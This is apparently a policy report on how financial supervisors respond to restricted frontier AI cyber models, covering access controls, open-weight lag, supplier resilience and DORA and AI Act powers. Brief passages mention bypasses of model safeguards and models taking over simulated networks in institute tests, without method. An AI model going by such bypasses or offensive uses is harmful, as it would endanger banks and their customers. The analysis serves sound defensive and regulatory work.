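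How much a new model release matters depends on what the supervisor asked banks to do. A bank that learns to install urgent patches in two days instead of twelve is better off whichever model comes next, but money spent on a product because it detects the typical behaviour of Mythos Preview may be wasted by the supervisor's deadline.

#### When attackers can download something similar

For most criminals, the important date is when a comparable open-weight model is released, because nobody can vet its users or switch it off. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

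AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, a gap of four months. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such networks.

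With a gap of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between 7 August and 7 November. The ECB's deadline was twelve weeks after the first of these dates and one week before the second. So banks that took until the deadline may have used up most or all of the head start that the restricted release was supposed to provide. But AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

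Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows roughly how far they had come by the end of July. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, it completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It did much worse at writing exploits. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average, according to CAISI (2026).

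A success rate of one in ten is low, but an attacker can try ten times, and the safeguards did not stop the model from making the attempts. The simulated network contained deliberate weaknesses and had no defenders, so the weaker exploit results are more reassuring for a bank that installs its patches.

Moonshot published the weights of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. That was four days after the ECB's deadline and just under seven months after the Mythos announcement, near the slow end of AISI's range. The timing alone does not show that K3.1 Pro can do what Mythos Preview could. To find out, someone would have to test it on the same networks and flaws.

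#### An official report that was out of date

The ESRB's report of 7 July described Anthropic's models as suspended, although the US government had lifted the controls a week earlier. The description was partly right in that foreign partners may still have been waiting for Mythos 5. But Fable 5 was available again, and a bank that relied on the report would have wrongly thought that it could not use that model.

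The mistake does little to weaken the ESRB's argument that EU firms cannot assume they will get early access to future models. If anything, the June events support it. But they also show how hard it is to describe current access in an official document, since access changed four times between 9 June and 1 July. A supervisor can avoid part of the problem by writing about what a bank should do if it has access to a model and if it doesn't, and listing who has which model on a web page that it can correct the same day.

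### A defence that can disappear overnight

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, Therese McCarthy Hockey of APRA gave a speech in Melbourne about what the order meant for Australian financial firms. Some Australian organisations had gained access to Mythos Preview only that month. She said a foreign regulator's decision can interrupt an important process as effectively as an outage or a cyberattack, and called this "sovereign access risk". She took no view on whether the US government was right.

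She wanted boards to treat AI models like any other critical supplier. They should know what the firm uses the model for, how important that use is, who controls access, where the model runs and what data it handles. They should also know what happens if the supplier withdraws the model, and what the firm would use instead.

The answers can differ a lot between two banks with the same model. Suppose two banks in Sydney have had a model like Mythos 5 for a year when a similar order arrives. The first bank used it once, to search its payment software for flaws, and found 300. When the service stops, the bank still has its list and can continue to fix them. The second bank uses the model to read every new patch, rate its urgency and write the instructions for installing it. Because this works well, the bank has moved four of the six people who used to do the job to other work. If the order comes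 at the same hour as the one in June, it is 7:21 on Saturday morning in Sydney. By Monday the second bank has two people to handle a growing queue of patches, and it does not know how long the model will be unavailable.

Withdrawal is worse for defenders than for many attackers. An export control affects customers who use a company's service under their own names. It doesn't affect criminals who have downloaded an open-weight model, and it may not matter much to those who use stolen accounts, because they can steal access to other models. The second bank would therefore lose its fastest defence while the attacks on it continued.

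Using two American suppliers protects a bank against a technical failure at one of them, but only partly against a decision in Washington. In June, a bank with OpenAI as its alternative could have continued with GPT-5.5 but could not have moved to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was limiting at the request of the same government. McCarthy Hockey also mentioned an earlier APRA review of 11 firms, some of which depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI and so lacked protection even against a technical failure at that provider.

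An open-weight model on the bank's own computers is a better fallback against withdrawal, because nobody else can switch it off or change it. It can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched them with. However, an open-weight model would be some months behind, and the leading ones are Chinese, which a bank's security department may not accept even if the model never connects to the internet.

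The cheapest fallback is the old procedure, if the bank keeps it usable. The second bank could have its staff rank the patches by hand for one week each quarter and see how far they fall behind. The bank would lose some of the efficiency that the model brought, but its board would learn how long the bank could manage without the model.

McCarthy Hockey said that nothing would find and fix flaws faster than AI, and she encouraged firms to use the models they could already get. But she did not want them to wait for access to the newest models before improving their security, or to confuse access with resilience. A bank can follow all of this advice if it uses AI to work faster but can still do the work, more slowly, without it.

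### What would help

#### Earlier notice

Supervisors could prepare better if they knew about new models before release. The US government has begun to arrange such notice for itself. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with it on which trusted partners can use the model early. The scheme is not fully voluntary, however. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not take part. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

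A foreign supervisor benefits from this only if somebody passes the information on. The release date, a summary of the test results and the names of the supervised firms with early access would be enough for it to decide whom to call first, even without access to the model. Sharing this information is probably the easiest remedy, and a developer could do it without a new law.

Thirty days is short, though, at about a seventh of the time between the Mythos announcement and the ECB's deadline. A supervisor may also find it hard to act on a secret without revealing it. If the ECB suddenly asked a hundred banks to install all their pending patches by the end of the month, many people would guess why. The developer also cannot warn anyone of a decision it does not know about. Anthropic had no time to prepare on 12 June, so notice of such a decision would have to come from the US government.

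#### Wider access for vetted firms

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the strongest cyber tools, but in June it had about 200 partners. Wider access would let more banks look for flaws before attackers do and reduce the advantage of large American banks over their competitors.

Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now slows defenders down more than finding them does. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and early user of Mythos Preview, reportedly found about 2,000 bugs with the model, around 400 of them of high or critical severity. A bank with a five-person security team would not be safer for having a list that long, and might be worse off if the list leaked.

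For software that many firms share, such as the payment-message program, it also makes more sense to give access to the company that writes it, because only that company can write the patch. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June were suppliers of this kind. Banks would still need to search for flaws in the programs they have written themselves and in the connections between their systems, which no supplier can do for them.

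McCarthy Hockey also proposed that firms with early access share what they learn with other firms and with their suppliers. This works for flaws in common products and new ways of using the model in defence, but less well for weaknesses in a bank's own systems, which the bank has good reason to keep private. Giving more organisations access also creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse the model, so Anthropic requires partners to meet security standards first.

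#### Testing before release

On 14 July, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before their release and on recovering from attacks. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a role that includes getting financial authorities in different countries to agree.

The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that outside institutes can test a model quickly before its weights are published. Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their results on 23 July. This gave readers four days before the planned date to consider what would change once the model could no longer be withdrawn. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They also could not have made Moonshot,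 a Chinese company, delay publication.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but the US government stopped the release three days after launch. Testing before release therefore does not make access dependable unless the governments involved also agree on which later discoveries would justify withdrawing a model.

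Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft a common scale for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much a bypass adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. The bypass in Amazon's report would probably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic is right that weaker models found the same flaws. The companies drafting the scale would have to follow it, so they have an incentive to make it lenient, which is a reason for public testers to take part. Even an imperfect scale would help a foreign supervisor judge whether the next reported bypass is likely to lead to another shutdown.

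#### Capability at home

A country can also try to depend less on others. The European Commission plans to start evaluating AI models itself in 2027, including their cyber abilities. It also plans to create a secure platform with ENISA for testing AI in cybersecurity. At AISI's doubling time, the best models would be able to complete tasks about 3.7 times as long at the start of 2027 as when Mythos was announced. The Commission's testers would therefore start well behind, but the ECB would have a public body in the EU to ask about a new model, much as British supervisors can ask AISI.

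To help a bank whose supplier has cut off its access to a model, Europe would need models that it controls, because evaluating a model does not help in that case. The ESRB counts one prominent developer headquartered in the EU, the French company Mistral. Building a competitor to the American companies would take far longer than the few months between their releases, and bank supervisors do not decide whether to pay for it.

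Banks and central banks could set up a more modest version now by running an open-weight model on computers in their own country and training their staff to use it. It would miss some of what Mythos 5 would find, but the second bank in Sydney would have a model to use on Monday morning.

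## How can a supervisor judge a model it cannot test?

A supervisor who cannot run a restricted model has to rely on what others have learned from it, or on trials with publicly available models. None of these substitutes is as good as testing the model itself, and most reveal little about any particular bank.

| Substitute | Who controls the information | How soon it arrives | What a supervisor learns about one bank |
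|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute's published tests | The institute, once it has the model | About a week after the announcement or release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Nothing directly |
| The developer's reports and briefings | The developer | Reports on the first day, briefings weeks later | Very little |
| Findings from firms with early access | Those firms | Often only after they have fixed the flaws | Which shared products to check |
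| Access held by another public body | That body | About two months, for the EU's cybersecurity agency | Little, unless the bank hands over its code |
| Trials with weaker models | The bank or the supervisor | At once | A lot, but with flaws missing |

### What each substitute can show

AISI's tests are the best public evidence of what an attacker could do with a given model, because the institute sets many models the same tasks. But it runs the tests on networks its own staff built, so a supervisor still has to work out how a real bank's network differs from those.

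A less obvious problem is that many authorities use the same results. Aldasoro and colleagues, the ESRB and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) all rely on AISI. The Commission cites it on how fast the models are improving. A supervisor who finds that all three documents agree still has only one set of measurements. If AISI's networks are too easy, all three documents overstate the risk.

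A developer can report on a model sooner than anyone else and cover details that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic published a technical assessment of Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, but the company chose what to include.

A briefing at least lets officials ask about what the company left out. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), asked Anthropic to brief the board on the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board on what Mythos has been* says the briefing was intended for finance ministries and central banks from the G20 group of large economies. Bailey had already named Mythos in a speech on 15 April as one of two events that had pushed cyber risk up regulators' rankings unusually fast.

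News of the planned briefing came out on 18 May, almost six weeks after the Mythos announcement. An FSB spokesperson told Reuters that the board welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms. Such a briefing can help a central bank decide how urgent the problem is, but is much less useful for examining a bank. Anthropic could hardly tell officials from some twenty countries which flaws in which bank were still open. It could more safely tell them, for example, how many of the unfixed flaws are in software that banks use and when the vendors expect to fix them.

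Banks with early access know the most about how the model performs on real banking systems, but they have good reason to keep quiet until they have fixed the flaws they found. Banks also often expect information in return for sharing theirs, and a bank without the model has little to offer. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that sharing arrangements may need to become faster and more reciprocal, with better legal protection.

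A supervisor has an advantage if some of the firms it oversees belong to groups with access to the model. The ECB, for instance, supervises euro area subsidiaries of large American banks. It could ask them what their parents' searches have found in systems the whole group uses.

Sometimes another public body has the model. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*, and ENISA reportedly had access by June. An agency with the model can help a supervisor more than a briefing can. For example, it can search for flaws in a free program that hundreds of banks use. But ENISA serves every sector, so hospitals and power companies will also want its time. It also does not have the programs that banks write for themselves.

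Trials with weaker models are the only substitute for testing the model itself that a bank or its supervisor fully controls. Chang (2026) reports in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU was testing Chinese open-weight models in October to learn what they can and cannot do. If a weaker model breaks into a bank's systems, a stronger one probably could too, but the bank learns very little if the weaker model fails.

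A bank with both kinds of model could measure how much the weaker one misses. Suppose it searches one of its own programs with a public model and finds 18 serious flaws, then searches again with Mythos Preview and finds 30, including the same 18. The public model found 60% of the 30. Another bank that finds 9 flaws with the public model could then guess that its program has about 15 and that it missed 6.

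This estimate would be rough, because the two programs may differ in age and quality, and Mythos Preview also misses flaws. But the 60% figure would be useful to every bank without access, and it would reveal almost nothing about the bank that supplied it. It may be the best single number for a supervisor to request from a bank with early access.

### "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction"

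In his ECB interview of 13 May, Elderson said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and that this lack made acting now even more critical. His argument depends on three premises: most defences do not depend on the model, attackers will get similar tools, and delay is harmful.

#### Most defences do not depend on the model

Elderson asked banks to take several steps that do not require Mythos. He asked them to use existing AI tools to search for flaws, to fix even minor flaws right away, and to update their resilience plans for a higher probability of severe disruption. He also told them to use information from public cybersecurity bodies such as CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions.

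Many specialists also thought that the basics mattered most. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* reports that some experts think Mythos amplifies existing risks rather than replacing them. Central Banking's *Busting Mythos*, for which the magazine spoke to around a dozen European authorities, also reports an emphasis on the basics. The "existing AI tools" were better than the phrase suggests, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 almost three weeks before the interview.

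Lack of access makes one of these defences, fixing flaws, more expensive. If Mythos can combine minor flaws into a serious attack, a bank that has the model can look for the dangerous combinations and fix those first, while a bank without it has to treat every minor flaw as urgent and pay for the extra testing and downtime.

#### Attackers will get similar tools

Elderson thought the time before such abilities spread was uncertain but likely short, "maybe even very short". He was broadly right. By late November many attackers were using cheap open-weight models, though these were still weaker than the best closed ones.

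This premise could also support the opposite conclusion, which is to wait. If strong models will soon be easy to get, banks will have them too.

#### Delay is costly

An attacker can use a new model on the first day, while a bank needs time to fix the weaknesses the model finds. Suppose a bank needs four months to speed up its patching, and it and its attackers both get a strong model on 1 September. If the bank starts on 1 May, it finishes as the model arrives. If it waits for the model, its patching will be too slow until January.

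Waiting does less harm when a bank is choosing which security product to buy, since a better one may come out next month. But faster patching and tested backups, which were most of what Elderson wanted, are useful against any attacker.

His conclusion therefore holds. Banks had good reason to act in May, but acting would not necessarily have made a bank as safe as one with the model.

### What if only the strongest model can find the flaw?

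When Elderson gave the interview, large American banks with Mythos were already fixing weaknesses it had found. Burger and Becker reported that Japan's three largest banks would probably get the model about two weeks later. An older tool might also have found some of those weaknesses. But if only the strongest model can find the rest, a euro area bank could do everything Elderson asked and still have flaws that its competitors in New York and Tokyo had fixed. Criminals would then have a reason to target that bank over its competitors.

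Part of the answer is that vendors' patches reach everyone. Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. Once the maker of an operating system fixes one of these flaws, a savings bank in Porto can install the same patch as JPMorganChase. The savings bank benefits from a search it did not pay for, provided it installs the patch before attackers work out how to use the flaw.

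This does not help with software that a bank wrote for itself, such as a ledger or payment program that its staff built decades ago and have added to ever since. No vendor will patch it, and other banks won't find its flaws when they search their own software. Aldasoro and colleagues include in-house software and legacy systems among the exposures that the industry and authorities should work on together.

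Attackers have more trouble with in-house software too, because they usually cannot read the code. But an intruder inside the bank's network may be able to copy the program and let a model look for flaws in it for as long as necessary.

How much a bank loses by not having the strongest model therefore depends a good deal on how much of its software it wrote itself. A supervisor can find this out without access to the model by asking the bank to list its important programs and who maintains each one.

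### Deciding whether one bank is prepared

Suppose an examiner has to decide whether a mid-sized bank is prepared for attackers with a model like Mythos Preview. She has AISI's public test report, an anonymised summary from a larger bank that has used the model, and the mid-sized bank's patching records for the past six months. The mid-sized bank buys most of its software but wrote its own ledger of account balances in the 1990s.

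In AISI's tests, the model started inside a simulated company network and took it over in 6 of 10 attempts. The examiner can conclude that the bank should no longer rely on an intruder getting stuck halfway. The 60% success rate may not apply to an attack on the bank, though, because the attacker would first have to get in and might then be noticed.

The bank's patching records list 40 patches for critical flaws. The bank installed 10 within two days, another 22 within its own limit of 14 days, and the remaining 8 late. It therefore met its own limit for 80% of the patches, but if attackers can turn a patch into an exploit in just over two days, it installed only 25% in time.

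The two calculations differ only in their assumption about the attacker, which is where information about the model matters. The examiner does not need that information to judge the eight latest patches, because they broke the bank's own rule regardless of what the model can do.

The larger bank's summary describes 12 routes by which an attacker could have reached an important system. Four of them combined flaws that the bank had rated as minor, but the share of minor flaws that are dangerous could be much smaller than a third. If the bank had 3,000 minor flaws, and each of the four routes used three that no other route used, then only 12 of the 3,000, or 0.4%, were part of a route.

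The examiner can reasonably suspect that the mid-sized bank has also underrated a few of its flaws, but she cannot tell which ones. The larger bank removed the names of its systems to protect itself, which also removed the details she would need to look for the same flaws at other banks.

None of this evidence covers the ledger, the program that stores every customer's balance. AISI has not tested it, the larger bank does not use it, and it is not in the patching records because those list only patches from vendors. Even if the bank had installed all 40 patches within a day, the ledger could still have a serious flaw.

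The examiner can therefore conclude from the late patches that the bank is unprepared, though even perfect patching records would not have shown that it was prepared. She also has no basis for estimating how likely a successful attack is, or for ranking this bank against the larger one, whose summary came from a much more thorough search.

The examiner can ask the bank to search the ledger with a public model, to reduce the number of systems that can connect to it, and to show that it can rebuild the balances from a clean copy within its impact tolerance. A threat-led penetration test, an authorised simulated attack on the bank's live systems, would help show whether staff notice an intruder. If the bank also had Mythos, it could search the ledger more thoroughly, but she would still need the results of the other checks.

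### Lagarde's complaint and the EU's own testers

Elderson was addressing banks, which can repair their systems but cannot decide who gets a model. Christine Lagarde has focused more on what Europe lacks. In May she spoke of the ECB's own disadvantage, and on 1 October she called European companies' restricted access to the best American models a problem, Bentzien (2026) reports in *EZB/Lagarde*.

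In the same speech, she said that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that can build up across many institutions (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). Access would help with some of these risks. An authority with a strong model could search a widely used program for flaws once, on behalf of a hundred banks. Without the model, it has to ask each bank whether it uses the program and wait for someone else to find the flaw. By November, Lagarde considered cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance (EconoTimes, *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026).

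Lagarde's and Elderson's positions are consistent, because a bank without the model can be worse off than a competitor that has it and still have no excuse for waiting.

The European Commission similarly complained in its action plan of 7 July that developers often do not explain how they choose who gets access, and that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It therefore plans to launch a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which should be operational in 2027. The new testers would examine what models can do, including in cyberattacks, and whether the developers' safeguards work.

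Their work would support the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most advanced models. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply that Agence Europe reported.

The new testers would give bank supervisors roughly what AISI does, which is tests of models rather than banks. A second institute would still be valuable because European authorities now rely so heavily on AISI's results. If its testers built their own networks and got similar results, supervisors could be more confident that AISI's networks were not unusually easy.

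However, the testers would need access to the models. The Commission describes the testers as a European option for developers that want or need an outside evaluation, so a developer could choose someone else. Since 2 August, the AI Office has had the power to request access to a model for evaluation, but this power does not extend to the ECB.

One of two other measures due by the end of 2026 is a blueprint for how developers could give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It should encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and set out what the EU would do if a developer or foreign government withdrew a model. The blueprint will be guidance and will create no new obligations for developers.

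The other is a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI models for defence on simulated networks. Participants will have to arrange their own model access and pay their own costs. A bank that already has a model can use the platform to learn how well it works before connecting it to real systems, but the platform will not provide restricted models to banks that cannot get them.

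Euronews (2026) called the plan a patchwork of existing tools and new initiatives, and reported that critics thought it typical of the EU to produce paperwork instead of solving hard problems. This criticism seems fair for the blueprint, which depends on developers' cooperation, but less fair for the evaluation capacity, which would add expertise the EU is short of.

The bigger problem with the evaluation capacity is that it may arrive too late. A 2027 start would come between nine and almost 21 months after the Mythos announcement. If open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, criminals may be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview before the EU's new testers have examined their first model.

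## What powers do supervisors have over firms and over AI developers?

A supervisor can try to use its legal powers to get information that other people's tests and briefings leave out. These powers are strong over the firms it supervises and weaker over those firms' suppliers. It usually has no power over a developer whose model only attackers use.

A bank must accept inspections and orders as a condition of its licence to take deposits. A software company needs no such licence, so supervisors have power over it only through its contracts with banks or under a special law for suppliers.

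The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets out supervisors' powers in the most detail. It has applied since January 2025 and covers twenty types of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms.

### What DORA requires of a bank

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank's board is ultimately responsible for technology risk. The board must approve the bank's strategy and budget for managing this risk, and its members must know enough to understand it (Article 5). They cannot hand the responsibility to the IT department or a supplier. Authorities can penalise individual board members for breaches, within the limits of national law.

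Articles 6 to 14 of DORA deal with managing the risk. The bank must list its systems and how they depend on each other, assess threats continuously, and review its attack scenarios at least once a year. It also needs a written policy on patches, but DORA sets no deadline for installing them. A supervisor can therefore ask for faster patching without a new law. The ECB did so in its July letter to banks, which the law firm Linklaters describes as based on DORA. The drawback is that a bank and its supervisor can disagree about how quickly the bank must install patches.

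DORA requires firms to run a suitable test at least once a year on every system that supports an important service. Its list of possible tests includes source code reviews "where feasible", so the examiner who worried about a bank's in-house ledger would have a legal basis for asking the bank to search it for flaws.

A bank must also report major incidents. It must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. Large euro area banks report to a national authority, which must immediately forward the report to the ECB.

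If a bank uses an AI model to search its software and finds 300 serious flaws that nobody has exploited, it has no incident to report. Article 19 lets the bank notify the authorities of a significant cyber threat but does not require it to, and the European Commission has until January 2028 to review that choice. The supervisor can still demand the list of flaws, because Article 50 entitles it to any document or data it considers relevant, but it has to know that there is something to ask for.

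#### Simulated attacks

Article 26 requires the firms that supervisors select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Each test covers several or all of the firm's important services. Large banks under direct ECB supervision must hire outside testers. The authorities approve the scope beforehand and afterwards receive a summary of the findings and the firm's plan for fixing them.

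A bank that completed a test in March 2026, just before the Mythos announcement, would not normally need another until March 2029, which is a long time at the present rate of AI progress. However, the supervisor can ask for an earlier test and can make sure that the next one covers attackers who use AI.

### What supervisors can learn through a bank's contracts

Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the EU's first annual report on incidents under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). A bank remains responsible for such failures, so DORA requires it to include certain rights in its contracts with suppliers.

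A bank that pays to use an AI model over the internet is buying a technology service, which DORA defines as an ongoing digital or data service. The bank must enter the contract in a register and show the register to its supervisor on request. If the model supports an important function, the bank must also tell its supervisor about the planned contract. Article 30 then requires stronger terms, including unrestricted rights for both the bank and its supervisor to inspect and audit the supplier, and a duty for the supplier to take part in the bank's penetration tests.

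A large AI developer might refuse to let every small customer inspect it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) doesn't force the developer to agree, but it bars a bank from using the model for a critical or important function unless the contract includes the required inspection rights. This protects the bank from a supplier it cannot check, but it could also slow European banks down when a developer offers them early access on standard terms.

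A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers probably has no supplier in this sense, because nobody provides it with an ongoing service. The bank therefore has nobody to inspect and must manage all the model's risks itself.

Contracts for important functions must also provide for a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. Such a clause would have helped little against the US order in June, which took effect immediately. But Article 15 of DORA called for standards to ensure that tests of continuity plans consider, where relevant, "the political risks in the respective providers' jurisdictions". Supervisors therefore have a good basis for asking a bank to rehearse the sudden loss of an American model.

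Article 26 allows a joint penetration test of a supplier that many banks share. The forty banks that use the same payment-message program could arrange one thorough test of its maker instead of forty smaller ones, if the maker agreed. This would partly solve the problem that no single bank has enough reason to pay for the search.

### Suppliers that authorities oversee directly

DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, designate the most important suppliers as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities use the banks' registers to see which banks depend on which suppliers.

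They designated 19 providers in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of specialised financial technology. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported on 3 December that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

The list includes an AI developer, Google, which makes the Gemini models. When a supplier belongs to a group, the authorities assess the services of the whole group, so they might examine Gemini as part of the cloud services that Google sells to banks. They have no similar way to examine a company that only makes models.

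This may change, as officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reports only that DORA could eventually cover AI companies. A developer can also apply for designation under Article 31, and the authorities must decide within six months.

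The criteria for designation are how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much their important functions rely on it, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor also counts, so a developer could qualify if banks use its model through a cloud company. Because all the criteria measure dependence, they would give the authorities no reason to designate a developer whose model no financial firm used, even if that model could break into European banks.

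#### What designation allows

One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each critical provider. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and make recommendations, including on how quickly the provider should issue patches.

If a provider refuses to hand over information or submit to an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total, which is only about 0.5% of its annual turnover.

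The penalty does not apply to a provider that answers every question and then rejects the recommendations. The provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow them, and the overseer can publicly name it if its reasons for refusing are inadequate. As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts, but this sanction falls on the banks, which may have no alternative provider.

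The procedure is also slow. The overseer has three months after an inspection to make recommendations. With the provider's 60 days, and up to 60 more between the supervisor warning a bank and making its decision, about seven months can pass before the bank has to stop using the service.

The overseer's inspection powers are also limited outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the provider consents and the foreign authority does not object (Article 36). Otherwise, it has to work with the documents it has. The authorities partly avoided this problem by designating some EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that their control over American cloud providers could still be limited.

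#### The British version

Under a 2023 law, the UK Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties. In July 2026 it designated the cloud providers Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and the government expects the list to stay short.

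The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (its banking and insurance supervisor) and the FCA oversee these suppliers jointly. Unlike the EU's overseers, they can give a supplier binding directions. But they oversee only the services on which the financial system depends, so designating a cloud company that also develops AI models does not give them oversight of all its AI research.

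In January 2026 the British and EU authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers. The agreement could spare a company that both sides have designated from answering the same questions twice, and help the authorities notice if the company gives them different answers.

### Does DORA give anyone a right to use a restricted model?

ActuIA's *AI & Banks*, an article about the ECB's May meeting with banks, correctly argues that DORA obliges European banks to manage the risk from Mythos but does not guarantee them access to it. No article of DORA entitles a bank or a supervisor to use a model that its developer has restricted.

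ActuIA locates the gap in Article 26, on penetration tests. That article regulates who conducts the tests and what they cover, and the testers have to find their own tools. They can simulate an attacker who has a Mythos-like model, but they may have to use a weaker model to do it.

The right to inspect a supplier comes closer to giving a bank access. It might let the bank's auditors see how a developer protects customers' data or handles outages. But the bank has this right only if it already has a contract with the developer, and inspecting how the developer runs its service doesn't let the bank use it.

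If a bank has the model, its supervisor can demand the search results, the instructions that staff gave the model, and the records of what they fixed. During an on-site inspection, an examiner could probably also ask an engineer to show how the bank uses the model. The developer's terms may prevent the examiner from running her own searches, and DORA does not clearly override those terms.

ActuIA adds that American banks have no right of access either and depend on Anthropic's choice of partners.

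### Australia, Canada and the United States

Australian supervisors should learn about serious weaknesses earlier than EU supervisors do. Under APRA's information security standard, CPS 234, in force since 2019, firms must report a material security incident within 72 hours, and a material weakness in their security controls within ten business days if they do not expect to fix it in time. A Sydney bank that used an AI model to find 300 flaws and could not keep up with the repairs might have to tell APRA even if nobody had attacked it, whereas in the EU it could wait for its supervisor to ask.

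APRA's standard on operational risk, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025. It requires firms to limit how long their critical operations can be down and to send APRA a list of their most important suppliers. Contracts with those suppliers must allow APRA to obtain information and visit the suppliers. Firms had until July 2026 at the latest to make older contracts comply. As under Article 30 of DORA, these powers over suppliers depend on their contracts with firms. CPS 230 does not let APRA designate an AI developer and oversee it directly.

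Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, relies more on guidelines, which are not laws but influence how it judges a firm. B-13, on technology and cyber risk, has applied since January 2024 and covers finding and patching vulnerabilities. E-21, on operational resilience, has applied in full since September 2026, except that firms have until September 2027 to finish testing all their critical operations. Both guidelines are addressed to firms, so if a developer refuses to answer a Canadian bank's questions, the Office can tell the bank to reconsider using the model, but the guidelines don't give the Office power to question the developer.

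The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American supervisors examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them itself. They do not have to designate the company first. The services listed are bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. That description fits payment processing better than searching for software flaws, so a company whose AI model does the latter could argue that the Act does not cover the company.

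If US supervisors won that argument, they would have an advantage over all other supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so US supervisors could inspect either company without asking a foreign government. But the Act, too, applies only to services for banks, so it would not cover a criminal's use of a model.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand from developers

The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office power over developers whether or not they serve banks. The Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

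The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess and commits signatories to sending the AI Office a report on each of these models.

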